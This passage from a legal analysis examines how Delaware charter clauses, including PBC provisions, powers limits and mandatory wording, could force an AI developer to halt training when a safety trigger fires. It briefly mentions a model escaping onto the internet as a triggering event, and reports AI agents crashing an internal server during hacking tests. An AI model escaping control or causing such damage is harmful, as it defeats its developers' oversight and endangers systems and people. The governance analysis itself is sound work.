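Under section 122(18), a term of a governance agreement is unenforceable "to the extent" that it is contrary to the charter or would have been illegal if included in the charter. This rule does not protect all charter language about pausing from a later deal with an investor.

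Suppose a cloud-computing company buys stock in an AI developer. In return, the developer promises not to suspend any training run for more than seven days without the investor's consent. The developer's charter contains this sentence: "The board shall have full authority to suspend training whenever safety requires." After a dangerous result, the directors want to suspend training for three months, but the investor refuses consent.

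The charter sentence would not help them. Under Section 122(18), a contract that restricts an action is not contrary to the charter merely because the charter "authorizes or empowers the board of directors" to take that action. Here the charter empowers the board to suspend training and the contract restricts that power, so both are effective and the investor can insist on the seven-day limit.

The Delaware Code needs something like this rule, even though it looks odd at first. Charters often include a general recital that the board manages the company. If that recital were enough to override a contract, almost every governance agreement would be unenforceable, because those agreements exist to restrict the board.

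The result changes if the charter says, "The corporation shall not conduct covered training while a triggering fact exists." This prohibition applies whether or not the board has authority to pause. The investor's consent right would require the company to do what its charter forbids, and would be unenforceable to that extent.

A well-advised investor might then ask for something subtler, such as a $2 billion fee for any suspension longer than seven days. The contract would not require training to continue, so the investor could argue that it was consistent with the prohibition. A drafter can make that argument harder by adding a sentence about contracts:

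"This Article prevails over any contract with a current or prospective stockholder, including a contract under section 122(18). A term that requires covered training, makes a stop depend on any person's consent, or imposes a payment because of a stop is contrary to this Article."

A court would be less certain to refuse enforcement of the fee than of the consent right, but the developer could at least point to words in the charter. The sentence is aimed at governance agreements, and the proviso in section 122(18) does not release the company from an ordinary contract to buy computing power.

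### Whether obeying a stop rule abandons the directors' duties

Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide carefully, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in the corporation's interest rather than their own. An opponent of a pause trigger could argue that it makes directors give up both duties, because a rule written years earlier would force them to stop even if they were convinced that a six-month stop would ruin the company or hand the lead to a reckless rival.

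Strong precedents support the concern that limits on a board can keep directors from carrying out their duties. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defense that a newly elected board could not remove for six months. The restriction covered only one decision, but it kept the new directors from fully carrying out their duties on an important matter. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the court rejected a bylaw that would have made a company pay certain election expenses of dissident stockholders even when the directors' duties required them to refuse.

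Neither restriction was in a charter, though. The *Quickturn* opinion points out that section 141(a) requires a company to put "any limitation on the board's authority" in the charter, and that Quickturn's charter contained none. The second sentence of section 141(a) lets a charter change the board's duties as well as its powers. A director who stops training under a valid charter clause has not abandoned a decision, because the clause had already taken that decision away from the director.

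Laster reaches much the same conclusion in the Goosehead opinion. He reasons that directors' duties come from their authority, so a charter that changes their authority also changes their duties. His best evidence is a term in the Moelis agreement that required the directors to recommend the founder's candidates, whoever they were. He had held the term invalid in 2024, partly because directors must give stockholders honest recommendations, but the Supreme Court's ruling meant that even this term could have gone in the charter. If a charter can make directors recommend a candidate they oppose, it can presumably also make them stop a training run they would prefer to continue.

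A narrower version of the objection relies on *Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe* (2004), in which Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, upheld a charter limit but warned that "more serious intrusions on core director duties" might be invalid. An AI developer's lawyers would argue that training models is at the core of its business. However, Strine's examples were approving mergers and charter amendments, which the DGCL specifically assigns to the board. The statute does not assign training to anyone. The plaintiff in *Moelis* also relied on Strine's warning, and the Supreme Court upheld none of the limits the warning might have implied.

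The argument that causes the most difficulty for an automatic trigger comes from two Delaware practitioners, Frederick Alexander and James Honaker. They wrote in 2008 that a charter can take managerial power from directors only by giving it to someone else who accepts the fiduciary duties that come with it. A trigger that automatically stops training gives that power to no one. On their view, a clause that let a trustee order a pause could be valid while an automatic one was not.

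The statute's wording suggests that a charter can remove powers from directors without transferring them to anyone else. Section 102(b)(1) allows provisions "limiting" directors' powers and does not require anyone to receive what the directors lose. "To such extent" in section 141(a) would also add little if a charter could only transfer powers. The *Moelis* plaintiff made a version of the argument that a charter can only transfer powers, which the Supreme Court neither accepted nor refuted. A cautious drafter could therefore leave the board with real responsibilities during a pause, such as securing the models, preparing the safeguards needed to restart and deciding whether to propose a charter amendment. That would make it harder to argue that the clause had left nobody in charge.

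### Duties that no charter can remove

Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or taking an improper personal benefit. Directors also remain liable for unlawful dividends and stock purchases. Officers get less protection because a charter cannot shield them from claims that the company brings or that stockholders bring on its behalf.

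The section preserves liability for damages and does not list duties, but a charter that cannot remove liability for disloyalty or bad faith also cannot give directors permission to be disloyal or dishonest. A pause trigger can end the directors' discretion to continue training, but it cannot excuse an executive who hides a test result to keep the trigger from firing, or a director with a stake in a rival who arranges a false result to set it off.

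The same section affects how much power a charter should give an outsider. If a charter gives someone a board power under section 141(a), then section 102(b)(7), which limits the liability a charter can excuse, treats that person as a director. An evaluator who can decide whether training stops might therefore take on some of a director's legal exposure. If the clause itself requires the stop and the evaluator only reports a measurement, the evaluator has a much stronger argument that it holds no board power.

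## Whether a public benefit corporation can accept a mandatory stop

The companies in the Moelis line of cases were ordinary corporations. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors have an extra duty to balance three sets of interests. A pause trigger decides in advance a question that this duty seems to leave to the directors, so anyone drafting one for either company has to explain how the trigger is consistent with the duty.

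### What the statute requires of PBC directors

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter's statement of purpose. It defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Preventing harm from AI would meet this definition.

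Under section 365(a), the board must run the company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute doesn't rank the three, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found no guidance in Delaware case law on how to weigh them. In its example, a board could give profit a weight of one third, or give it only 20% and each of the others 40%. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) noted in August that Delaware's courts had not yet defined what the balance requires.

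Section 365(b) gives directors wide discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is "informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose tests suggest, without proving it, that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The statute would very likely protect a board that stops training at a cost of $5 billion, and also a board that continues because it expects the model to speed up vaccine research.

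Even directors who fail this test will rarely pay damages. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. The usual charter clause protecting directors from damages therefore covers it. Section 367 also bars any suit to enforce balancing unless the plaintiffs own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

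A PBC board that wants to pause can therefore do so with little legal risk. The harder case is a board that has weighed the interests and wants to continue, but whose charter forbids it.

### The argument that the clause is invalid

Suppose a PBC's charter contains the sentence "The corporation shall not conduct covered training while a triggering fact exists", and an outside evaluator reports such a fact. The directors study the report and decide that the balance favors training, because they believe the danger is remote and a stop would cost stockholders billions and delay new drugs for patients.

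A stockholder who wanted a court to strike down the clause could start by arguing that section 365(a) lacks the exception for charter provisions that section 141(a) contains. The legislature knew how to write such an exception for PBCs, because the rule on bad faith in section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". The natural inference is that a charter can change the consequences of failing to balance but not the duty to balance.

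Section 361 adds to the problem because the rest of the DGCL applies to a PBC "except to the extent this subchapter imposes additional or different requirements", so section 365 overrides the permission in section 141(a) wherever the two differ. Section 102(b)(1) does not solve this, because it excludes charter provisions that are contrary to Delaware law. Section 366(c) lists some things that a PBC's charter may require, such as more frequent reports on the public benefit or certification by an outside body, but it does not list overriding the balance.

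If the stockholder is right, the clause might be void. A defender could answer that the company might lawfully have given up its PBC status and then adopted the same clause. On Laster's reading of the Moelis decision, such a lawful option might make the clause voidable rather than void, but the Moelis litigation did not involve a PBC.

This argument is stronger than most objections to pause triggers in ordinary corporations because it relies on statutory text rather than a general policy about boards. It probably still fails, but some replies to it are weak.

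### How the replies hold up

Section 141(a) lets a charter take decisions away from directors. That alone does not settle whether a PBC can accept a mandatory stop, because section 365(a) may displace this permission for PBCs.

A better reply starts from the wording of section 365(a), which sets out how the board must "manage or direct the business and affairs" of the company. Such a rule can coexist with a charter provision that limits the board's authority. On this reading, directors must balance interests only when making choices the charter leaves open to them, so section 361 has no conflict to resolve. Section 365(b) also fits this reading, because it protects a director's "decision implicating the balance requirement". If the charter already prohibits a training run, the directors have no decision to make about whether to start it.

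Other limits on PBC boards support the same conclusion. Directors cannot issue more shares than the charter authorizes, even if they are sure the money would benefit humanity. They cannot skip the report on the public benefit that section 366 requires every two years, even if stockholders would rather save the expense. OpenAI's directors cannot sell the company without the nonprofit's written approval, even if their own balancing favors a sale. An opponent of mandatory stops can distinguish the share limit and the report because the DGCL itself provides for both. The nonprofit's approval right is harder to distinguish. If directors must always be free to act on their own balancing, that right looks invalid too.

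A court would have to distinguish a charter clause that removes an option from one that dictates how directors weigh the options they have. A clause requiring a PBC's directors always to choose the most profitable course would be the second kind. A lawyer could describe it as a limit on their authority, but it would leave nothing of the duty to balance. A ban on defined training runs removes an option. During a stop, the board would still balance the three interests when deciding which safeguards to build, what to do with idle chips, and whether to keep selling its existing models. But the more of the business a stop covers, the less the board has left to balance, and the weaker the argument that the stop only limits the directors' authority.

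Defenders of the clause can also argue that the stockholders did the balancing when they adopted it. The statutory text gives this argument only modest support. Section 365(a) puts the duty to balance on the board, and stockholders can generally vote in their own interest. Section 362(a) helps the argument a little more, because it requires balanced management without specifying who must do the balancing.

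Whether the directors have balanced the three interests can depend on how the clause entered the charter. An amendment ordinarily starts with a proposal from the board, so the directors can weigh the interests then and record their reasons, and section 365(b) would protect that decision. If a founder files the original charter before there is a board or any stockholders, nobody has balanced those interests.

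Directors who propose a trigger in 2027 cannot weigh the risks and benefits of a model built in 2031, so their balancing goes out of date. Their successors can reconsider the trigger and propose an amendment, but they have to keep training stopped while the stockholders decide.

Neither Fried and Reiter nor Latsonas found a court decision on what balancing requires, or on when a charter may exclude a question from it. Judges usually prefer to read two statutory provisions so that both have effect. They can do that here by requiring directors to balance only the choices still open to them, so a court would probably adopt this reading for a narrow stop.

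### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's charter already departs from ordinary balancing on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission. The provision, which Fried and Reiter quote at length, begins with the words "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors" and then requires the board to "solely consider the Mission".

The opening words look like an attempt to satisfy section 365(a). Read literally, they have the board balance the interests and then ignore everything except the mission, which is hard to do in a single decision. They make more sense if the interests were balanced once, when OpenAI adopted the charter, and the mission was given priority on safety. A major developer's charter therefore already uses the argument that balancing can happen at adoption.

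Under the provision, directors also satisfy their fiduciary duties by complying, and neither they nor the officers have "any liability whatsoever" for doing so. The drafter of a pause trigger could usefully copy this protection for directors who obey a stop. But it would not save an invalid rule, because a charter cannot make a rule lawful by declaring that compliance with it is lawful.

A breach of OpenAI's rule would be much harder to prove than a breach of a stop rule, because OpenAI's rule restricts only the directors' reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed hacking tests three days after its AI agents had crashed an internal server. To prove that this breached the mission-only rule, a plaintiff would need evidence of what the directors considered, if the question reached them at all. Not For Private Gain (2026) could say only that the episode "raises questions" about compliance. If the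 charter had barred such tests after a server crash until an outside evaluator approved the repair, the plaintiff would need the dates of the crash, the approval and the restart.

On the balancing question, though, OpenAI's mission-only rule is harder to defend than a mandatory stop, because it forbids directors to consider interests that section 365(a) requires them to balance. Under a stop rule, directors lose one choice but still balance every interest in their other decisions. If the mission-only rule is valid, a narrow stop should also survive the balancing objection. A court that struck down the mission-only rule could still uphold a stop.

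Informed readers on different sides have assumed that a charter can do what OpenAI's does. Fried and Reiter, who think OpenAI's structure is risky for investors, treat the rule as binding. Not For Private Gain (2025), in a May letter co-signed by the law professor Michael Dorff, had asked the attorneys general for a broader rule that put the mission first in everything. The letter cites section 102(b)(1) and treats balancing as a default that the charter can change. But that section does not authorize the clause if it is contrary to section 365(a), and whether it is contrary is the point in dispute.

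The attorneys general's acceptance is also some evidence that the rule is valid. The memorandum with the California Attorney General describes it as "consistent with Section 141(a)", and Delaware's statement uses the same phrase, according to Not For Private Gain. Delaware's Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, is unlikely to have demanded a term she thought plainly unlawful. OpenAI would also look bad if it challenged a rule it had agreed to in order to complete its restructuring.

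That evidence is limited. Neither description of the rule mentions section 365, the source of the difficulty. In the California memorandum, the phrase about section 141(a) appears in a list of representations by OpenAI, and the Attorney General's office stated that it was "expressly and solely relying" on those representations and the information OpenAI had supplied. The office promised only not to object, on several conditions, and reserved all its rights. The memorandum also does not decide the parties' rights in any other litigation. A stockholder who sued in the Court of Chancery would not be a party to it, and the judge could disagree with both attorneys general. Neither attorney general had to consider whether a charter may compel a halt to training, because OpenAI's charter does not compel one.

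### Two ways to word the stop

A drafter could make the stop part of the stated public benefit:

"The specific public benefit is to develop advanced AI for the good of humanity, including by halting covered training while a triggering fact exists."

Putting the stop in the benefit clause has some appeal. Section 362 requires such a clause anyway, and the wording makes the stop part of the company's purpose. It would also be very hard to attack as inconsistent with balancing, but only because the stated benefit is one of the three interests that directors balance, so they could weigh the stop against the other two. The company could admit that the triggering fact existed, produce minutes showing that the directors had weighed a halt against the stockholders' losses, and claim the protection of section 365(b). The plaintiff would then have to show that no sensible person could have approved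 the decision.

The benefit clause's one advantage used to be that it was hard to change. Under Delaware's 2013 act creating public benefit corporations, a company needed approval from two-thirds of each class of stock to change its stated benefit. The current subchapter has no such requirement.

The alternative is a separate article that explains how it relates to balancing:

"The corporation shall not conduct covered training while a triggering fact exists. This Article limits the authority of the board under sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) and is not part of the corporation's public benefit. The directors shall balance the interests listed in section 365(a) in every decision that this Article leaves to them, including how to manage a stop and whether to propose an amendment. They have no authority to continue or resume covered training during a stop on the ground that the balance favors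 it."

The second sentence makes it hard for the company to argue that the stop is only one factor among several. The third gives a judge a way to reconcile the article with section 365(a), and names real decisions that the directors still have to make. The last sentence covers a board that has balanced the interests and wants to keep training. If the company adopts the article by amendment, it can add a recital like OpenAI's stating that the directors weighed all three interests before proposing it. The directors should have done that weighing, and the minutes should record it.

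The separate article is more vulnerable to the invalidity argument because it openly removes a choice from the board. That risk is worth taking because the benefit wording would probably never stop a training run that the directors wanted to continue.

A developer could avoid the problem by remaining a conventional corporation, since section 368 confines the balancing duty to PBCs. But its directors would lack the protection that section 365(b) gives to a voluntary pause. They might need that protection if a danger appeared that the trigger did not cover.

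## Limiting the company's purpose or limiting its powers

The separate article for a public benefit corporation forbids the corporation to conduct covered training and also takes that decision away from its directors. A drafter could try a third limit by narrowing the company's purpose. A board that obeys its charter would stop training under any of the three. The choice among them matters when a board disobeys, especially if it has signed a contract with an outside company that expects payment.

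### Purpose, powers and authority

A company's purpose is the business it exists to carry on, and its powers are the methods it may use. *The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a retail shoe company, which needs the power to make contracts and borrow money in order to sell shoes. For an AI developer, training models fits both descriptions because it is a large part of the business and also the method of making something to sell.

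Section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code requires a charter to state the company's business or purposes, but a founder can satisfy this by writing that the company may engage in "any lawful act or activity". All lawful activities are then within the company's purposes, "except for express limitations, if any". Training a model is generally lawful, so a company with this standard wording may train models even if its charter never mentions AI. Vague language elsewhere in the charter, such as the word "responsible" in Anthropic's stated benefit, is unlikely to count as an express limitation.

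Companies get most of their powers by default. Section 122 lists 18 of them, including the power to use property, make contracts and carry on operations, and a charter doesn't need to repeat them. Section 121 adds incidental powers and limits all these powers to what is "necessary or convenient" to the purposes in the charter. A narrower purpose therefore means narrower powers. If a charter confined the shoe company to shoes, the company could borrow money to open a second shop but probably not to open a movie theater.

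Under section 122, a corporation has the listed powers "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation". The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), the bill that added those words, states that a charter may still limit these default powers and may make the limit depend on an outside fact. For example, it suggests that a charter could state that the corporation "lacks the power and authority" to make certain contracts with stockholders. A synopsis only explains a bill, but this one is good evidence of what the legislature meant, and its reasoning is not confined to contracts.

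Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit the powers of the corporation, the directors or both. If the charter limits only the directors' powers, the company could still lawfully train, but the directors, who normally make that decision, could not authorize it.

### What happens when a company exceeds its powers

In the early United States, a state legislature had to pass a law to create each corporation, and that law set out the company's powers, as Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* explains. Courts came to treat acts outside those powers as *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". Either side could use the doctrine to escape an otherwise lawful contract. A company that regretted a purchase could cite its own charter to avoid paying, and a supplier that had found a better customer could cite the same charter to avoid delivering.

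Delaware abolished most of this doctrine in 1967 with section 124. An act is no longer invalid just because the company lacked the power to do it, but three kinds of plaintiff can still raise the lack of power. A stockholder can sue the company to stop the act. The company, or stockholders suing on its behalf, can seek compensation from the directors and officers responsible. The Attorney General can sue to stop the unauthorized business or to dissolve the company.

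New York's statute, in the New York State Senate's *Defense of ultra vires*, has nearly the same wording. Casebriefs' *711 Kings Highway Corp. v. F.I.M.'s Marine Repair Serv., Inc* describes a 1966 New York case in which a landlord rented a building for use as a movie theater to a company whose charter did not allow it to run one. The landlord sued to get out of the lease, and the court dismissed the suit because a landlord is not on the statute's list. Another Casebriefs summary adds that the landlord could not avoid the rule by arguing that the parties had not yet performed the lease.

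Delaware judges have disagreed about how far section 124 reaches. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2012) considered a merger that allegedly broke a charter term requiring equal payment for every share of common stock. The company's alleged controller had exchanged some of his shares for a stake in the new private company, which other holders could not do. The plaintiff had dropped its attempt to block the merger, which had since closed. Noble held that section 124 barred the claim that the merger was invalid. The plaintiff could still sue the directors for approving it, because the statute protects the corporation's act and not the conduct of the people who caused it.

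*Section 124 Unchained*, a Widener Law blog post, objects that the company plainly had the power to merge and that a term about dividing the proceeds has nothing to do with corporate power. It warns that, on Noble's approach, section 124 might even protect a merger that closed without the supermajority vote its charter required. The following March, Vice Chancellor Laster read the section more narrowly. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Carsanaro v. Bloodhound Technologies, Inc* (2013), he held that section 124 concerns whether a company could do something at all, and does not protect an act done in breach of the statute. The two rulings can coexist because Laster's case involved the statute and Noble's involved a charter, but a drafter cannot be sure which approach a court would take to an ordinary charter prohibition. Under either approach, an express statement that the company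 lacks a power falls under section 124.

The stockholder's suit to stop the act is the most useful of the three for a pause trigger. A court can declare a merger invalid, but declaring a training run invalid would accomplish nothing because the model would still exist. A suit filed after the run has finished would be too late to stop it. But the Widener post points out that if a completed act can't be challenged, a stockholder has a stronger argument for an emergency order before it happens.

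### A compute contract signed during a stop

Suppose an outside evaluator reports a triggering fact on March 1 and the stop begins. On March 10 the directors approve a $3 billion contract with a cloud company, and the chief executive signs it. The developer promises to start a covered training run on April 1 and to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them. The cloud company spends $200 million preparing the equipment and expects a $600 million profit.

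If the charter limits the developer's powers, the contract is still valid. The developer cannot use its charter to avoid paying, and the cloud company cannot use it to leave. But a stockholder can ask the court to stop the training run. If both companies are parties to that suit, the court may also set the contract aside where this would be fair, and may award the cloud company compensation for its losses. Section 124 does not let the court count "anticipated profits" as a loss, so the cloud company might recover its $200 million but not the $600 million.

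A limit on purpose has much the same effect, because the company's powers extend only as far as its purposes, but it gives the developer's lawyers more to argue about. They could say that the contract is "convenient" to business the company may still carry on, because the chips would also run existing models for customers, or because paying for them now keeps them available for when training resumes. These arguments would not excuse the promise to train on April 1, but they could help the directors defend the rest of the deal.

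If the charter limits only the directors, the developer still has the power to train, and the dispute is about whether anyone had authority to commit it to this contract. Noble cites authority that such questions belong to agency law, the law on when one person can bind another, and not to a statute like section 124. Under agency law, an unauthorized signature generally binds a company if the company led the other side to reasonably believe that the signer had authority. A cloud company that knew nothing about the stop would have a good case, but if it had read the charter and the evaluator's report, its case would be poor and the developer might be able to get out of the contract. The limit that sounds mildest could therefore leave the outside party worst off. However, a court that took Noble's broad view of section 124 might treat this breach as a lack of power too, and the contract would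 stand.

The directors could be liable under all three clauses if they knew about the stop. Noble left open which duty directors breach when they make a company violate its charter, but suggested that this resembles making the company break the law, which courts usually treat as disloyalty. The company, or stockholders on its behalf, could sue them for its losses, which might be most of the $3 billion if the chips sat idle. A director who carelessly missed the evaluator's report would be in a better position, because a charter can excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

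A contract signed in February, before the trigger, would raise no question about power or authority to sign it. The stop would still forbid the training, but the developer would probably owe the money anyway. Before signing large computing commitments, developers should therefore negotiate a right to suspend payments during a stop.

### Companies that may do only one thing

Lenders have long relied on charters that restrict both a company's business and its powers. A bank that lends against a shopping center wants the center's rent to repay the loan even if the owner's other businesses fail, so the owner puts the center into a separate company, called a special purpose entity (SPE). The SPE's governing documents bar it from doing other business or taking on other debt.

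Advanta Leasing Receivables Corp. VIII, formed in Nevada in 1999, existed to buy leases, loans and similar assets and raise money against them. Article Sixth of its charter limits both the company's business and its powers to one list of 14 items, the last of which covers incidental acts.

Article Eighth instead lists what the company may not do without written consent from certain outside parties to its financing. The list includes merging, forming subsidiaries, borrowing on the company's general credit and amending these restrictions. The article applies despite any law that would otherwise give the company the power to do these things. A bankruptcy petition also needs the votes of all the directors and the holders of all the stock. If fewer than two independent directors are in office, the board has to wait until stockholders or directors fill the seats.

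The shopping center owner General Growth Properties put such restrictions to a large test in April 2009, when it filed for bankruptcy along with 387 affiliates and subsidiaries. Cook-Dubin calls it the largest real estate bankruptcy up to that time. Many of the companies were SPEs, and some could file only if their independent directors or managers all agreed. Kirkland & Ellis, which represented General Growth, quotes typical language requiring those directors or managers, "to the extent permitted by law", to "consider only the interests of the company, including its respective creditors".

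Several lenders asked the court to dismiss some of the SPEs' cases. They complained that these companies had healthy cash flow and no defaults, and that General Growth had replaced the independent directors just before the filing, according to Mondaq's *GGP Ruling Exposes Weaknesses in Popular Bankruptcy Remote SPE Structures*. Judge Allan Gropper refused in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009). He found that the managers, including the independent ones, had not broken the law or breached their duties by having the SPEs file alongside their parent, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2009).

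The limits on what each company could own and owe held up better. Mondaq (2009) reported that the judge considered the lenders' fundamental protections still in place, and that nothing in the ruling implied merging one company's assets and debts with another's. The restriction that depended on a person's consent failed because the parent could replace that person. A pause trigger that lets training continue with one independent director's approval would have the same weakness.

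General Growth is not a close precedent for a training stop, though. Courts are wary of agreements that keep a company out of bankruptcy, because federal law gives companies access to bankruptcy protection. No similar federal policy protects a company's ability to do training runs.

### The same stop drafted three ways

All three drafts need a beginning and an end. The phrase "while a triggering fact exists" works for a condition that can pass, such as a missing safeguard. It works badly for an event. If a model escapes onto the internet in March, it will always be a fact that it escaped, and a court could read the stop as permanent. A separate sentence avoids this:

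"A stop begins when a triggering fact occurs and ends when the restart condition is met."

A purpose clause could then read:

"The purpose of the corporation is to engage in any lawful act or activity under the General Corporation Law of Delaware, except covered training during a stop."

This is an express limitation, so it would override the usual breadth of "any lawful act", but it is an odd way to write a temporary rule. If a company's stated public benefit is developing advanced AI, its charter would set out that purpose and periodically withdraw much of it. An investor could also argue that keeping the training staff and idle chips, which the company would need for any restart, served only the excluded business.

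A limit on directors is simpler:

"During a stop, the directors have no authority to approve or continue covered training."

The directors regain their authority when the stop ends, and the company itself is unchanged. However, this sentence does not settle whether the stockholders could approve the training instead, and agency law determines its effect on outside contracts. The sentence also makes it less certain that a stockholder or the Attorney General could use section 124.

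A powers clause would read:

"During a stop, the corporation lacks the power and authority to conduct covered training, or to promise to conduct it before the stop ends. The corporation keeps all its other powers, including the power to secure and test its models and prepare to resume training. The power to conduct covered training returns when the stop ends, but its return does not authorize training conducted during the stop."

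This version suits a temporary stop best. Advanta's charter lists everything the company may do, which makes sense for a company with a single purpose. An AI developer does many things and needs to stop only one of them for a while, so its charter should name the forbidden act and leave its other activities unrestricted. The first sentence applies no matter who orders the training, and clearly brings the dispute within section 124. It also covers the cloud company's contract, which promised training on April 1, but still lets the developer reserve chips for use after the stop.

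The drafter should also add the sentence about directors, to make clear that the board cannot approve the training on the ground that the balance of interests favors it. The final words of the powers clause cover a board that keeps training during a stop and later meets the restart condition. Without those words, the directors could argue that regaining the power to train cured their earlier breach.

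## Mandatory and discretionary wording

Suppose an outside evaluator reports exactly the result that a charter names as dangerous, and the directors read the report, discuss it for an hour and vote to keep training. If a stockholder sues over that vote, the outcome will depend largely on the verb in the clause. The directors have probably done nothing wrong if the charter says the company "may" pause, but they could not authorize more training if it says the company "has no power" to train.

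### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that a company's directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption with evidence such as a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. Otherwise the decision stands if it was rational, and judges do not usually ask whether it was good. The Delaware Court of Chancery has called this standard "bare rationality".

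The rule exists because companies have to take risks, and judges know less than directors about which ones are worth taking. The rule makes it very hard for a plaintiff to challenge a training run they think is dangerous. Experts disagree about what frontier models can do, so a board can rationally hold almost any belief about the next model.

But the business judgment rule protects only decisions that the directors have the power to make. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hsu v. ODN Holding* (2017) quotes the legal scholar Adolf Berle, who wrote in 1931 that corporate action "must be twice tested". A court asks first whether the company had the power to act and used it properly, and then whether the directors behaved as fiduciaries should. The rule helps directors defend their behavior under the second test, but it cannot give them a power that the charter withholds.

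### Five wordings in order of force

The table runs from the weakest wording to the strongest. X stands for the triggering fact.

| Wording | What a plaintiff must prove | What the court reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "may pause" | The directors had a conflict, acted in bad faith or were grossly careless | Whether the decision was rational, unless the plaintiff proves one of these |
| "shall consider pausing" | The directors never considered it, or only pretended to | The board's process |
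| "shall pause if the board determines that X has occurred" | The board made the determination and training continued, or it refused to make it in bad faith | The directors' honesty and methods |
| "shall pause if X occurs" | X occurred and training continued | Whether X occurred |
| "has no power to train while X persists" | X occurred, still persists, and the company is training | Whether X persists |

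"May pause" adds almost nothing, because a board can already pause training without such a clause. "Shall consider pausing" creates a duty, but the directors can satisfy it with one meeting, and a stockholder who proved that they had skipped the meeting would win only an order to hold it. Anthropic's July 2026 statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" would be a term of this kind if the company put it in its charter.

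The wording most likely to mislead a drafter is "shall pause if the board determines", because it looks mandatory. It requires the company to pause only once the board has made the determination, and directors who want to keep training will not make it. Any lawsuit will then be about whether they were honest.

### When the trigger depends on what the directors believe

The closest precedents are about money. *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (Ridgely, 2011), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, concerns preferred stock that investors bought from ThoughtWorks for $26.6 million. The charter required the company to buy the stock back, on certain conditions, out of "funds legally available", and the board decided how much that was. According to Stout's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, the board arrived at $500,000, repeated the process in each of the next sixteen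 quarters, and offered nearly $4 million in all.

The investors argued unsuccessfully that the phrase meant the company's entire surplus, roughly its net assets minus the face value of its stock. As Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* explains, the board had made its own determinations, so the investors had to prove that it acted in bad faith, relied on unreliable methods and data, or reached a result so wrong that it amounted to fraud. Their expert had not considered how much the company could spend and still stay in business.

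In *Continental Investors Fund LLC v. Tradingscreen Inc*, Laster (2021) applied the same test to a charter clause that did not mention the board's opinion. The clause set out what would happen if the company had "insufficient cash" to buy back its preferred stock. Laster treated the amount available as a "judgment-laden" question for a committee of directors. The four-day trial involved 662 exhibits and four experts. There was evidence that the chief executive had told the finance chief to stop looking for loans that might have paid for the buyback, and the chief executive's testimony was often not credible. The investor still failed to prove bad faith or either of the test's alternatives, and lost its claim to eight years of interest at 13%.

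The investor did win a smaller claim. By July 2020 the company plainly had enough money to buy all of the investor's shares, but it waited until August. Laster awarded the unpaid interest for the delay without examining what the directors had believed.

So a mandatory verb is not enough. A clause that says the company "shall pause if a model becomes capable of causing serious harm" never mentions the board's opinion, but the company would argue that serious harm is just as judgment-laden as available cash. The argument has a weakness. Courts have a particular reason to defer on buybacks, since one that is too large can bankrupt the company, and a pause trigger exists precisely because its authors did not want to rely on the board's view of the danger. Still, a drafter can deal with it in two sentences:

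"Whether a triggering fact has occurred is a question of fact for the court. No determination by the board or an officer is entitled to deference."

Management can also change its estimates when it has a reason to. In the ODN case, according to the complaint, the officers said in 2012 that the company needed to keep $10 million in cash. A few months later, the main investor asked for $45 million of the roughly $50 million the company had, and the finance chief advised that $2 million would be enough. Some of this is likely whenever a developer's staff decide how close a model is to a threshold. A fiduciary out, which frees directors from a restriction when they think their duties require it, would bring the same problem into an otherwise strict clause.

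### What happens if the board does nothing

Two clauses can contain the same fact and the word "shall" and still work differently:

"If a triggering fact occurs, the board shall order a stop."

"A stop begins when a triggering fact occurs."

Suppose the triggering fact occurs and the directors never meet. Under the first sentence, the board is in breach, but the pause has not begun. The engineers have no order to halt, and the officers can truthfully say that the charter required the board, not them, to act. A stockholder would have to ask a court to order the directors to vote. A board split three to three could fail to order the pause even though no director had refused to follow the charter.

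Under the second sentence, the stop began on Friday. If the charter also has a powers clause, anyone who keeps the run going is exceeding the company's powers. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery listed charter limits on corporate or director power among the solutions already available. The stockholder in that case wanted Meta's directors to weigh the harm the company might do to investors' other holdings.

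Charters often use automatic terms for stock. The founders' Class F share at Anthropic, for example, is supposed to lapse without a vote once too few of them remain in their holding company. But a share's voting rights exist only in law, so a legal document can end them. A training run is thousands of chips drawing power in a building, and they will keep running until a person halts them. An automatic stop therefore needs an instruction to go with it:

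"The chief executive shall halt all covered training within 24 hours after learning that a stop has begun. The stop does not depend on any act of the board or of an officer."

The words "after learning" matter because an automatic stop can begin before anyone at the company knows about it. Without them, an honest chief executive could breach the instruction because of a test result that an evaluator had not yet sent.

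### Companies that must shut down on a date

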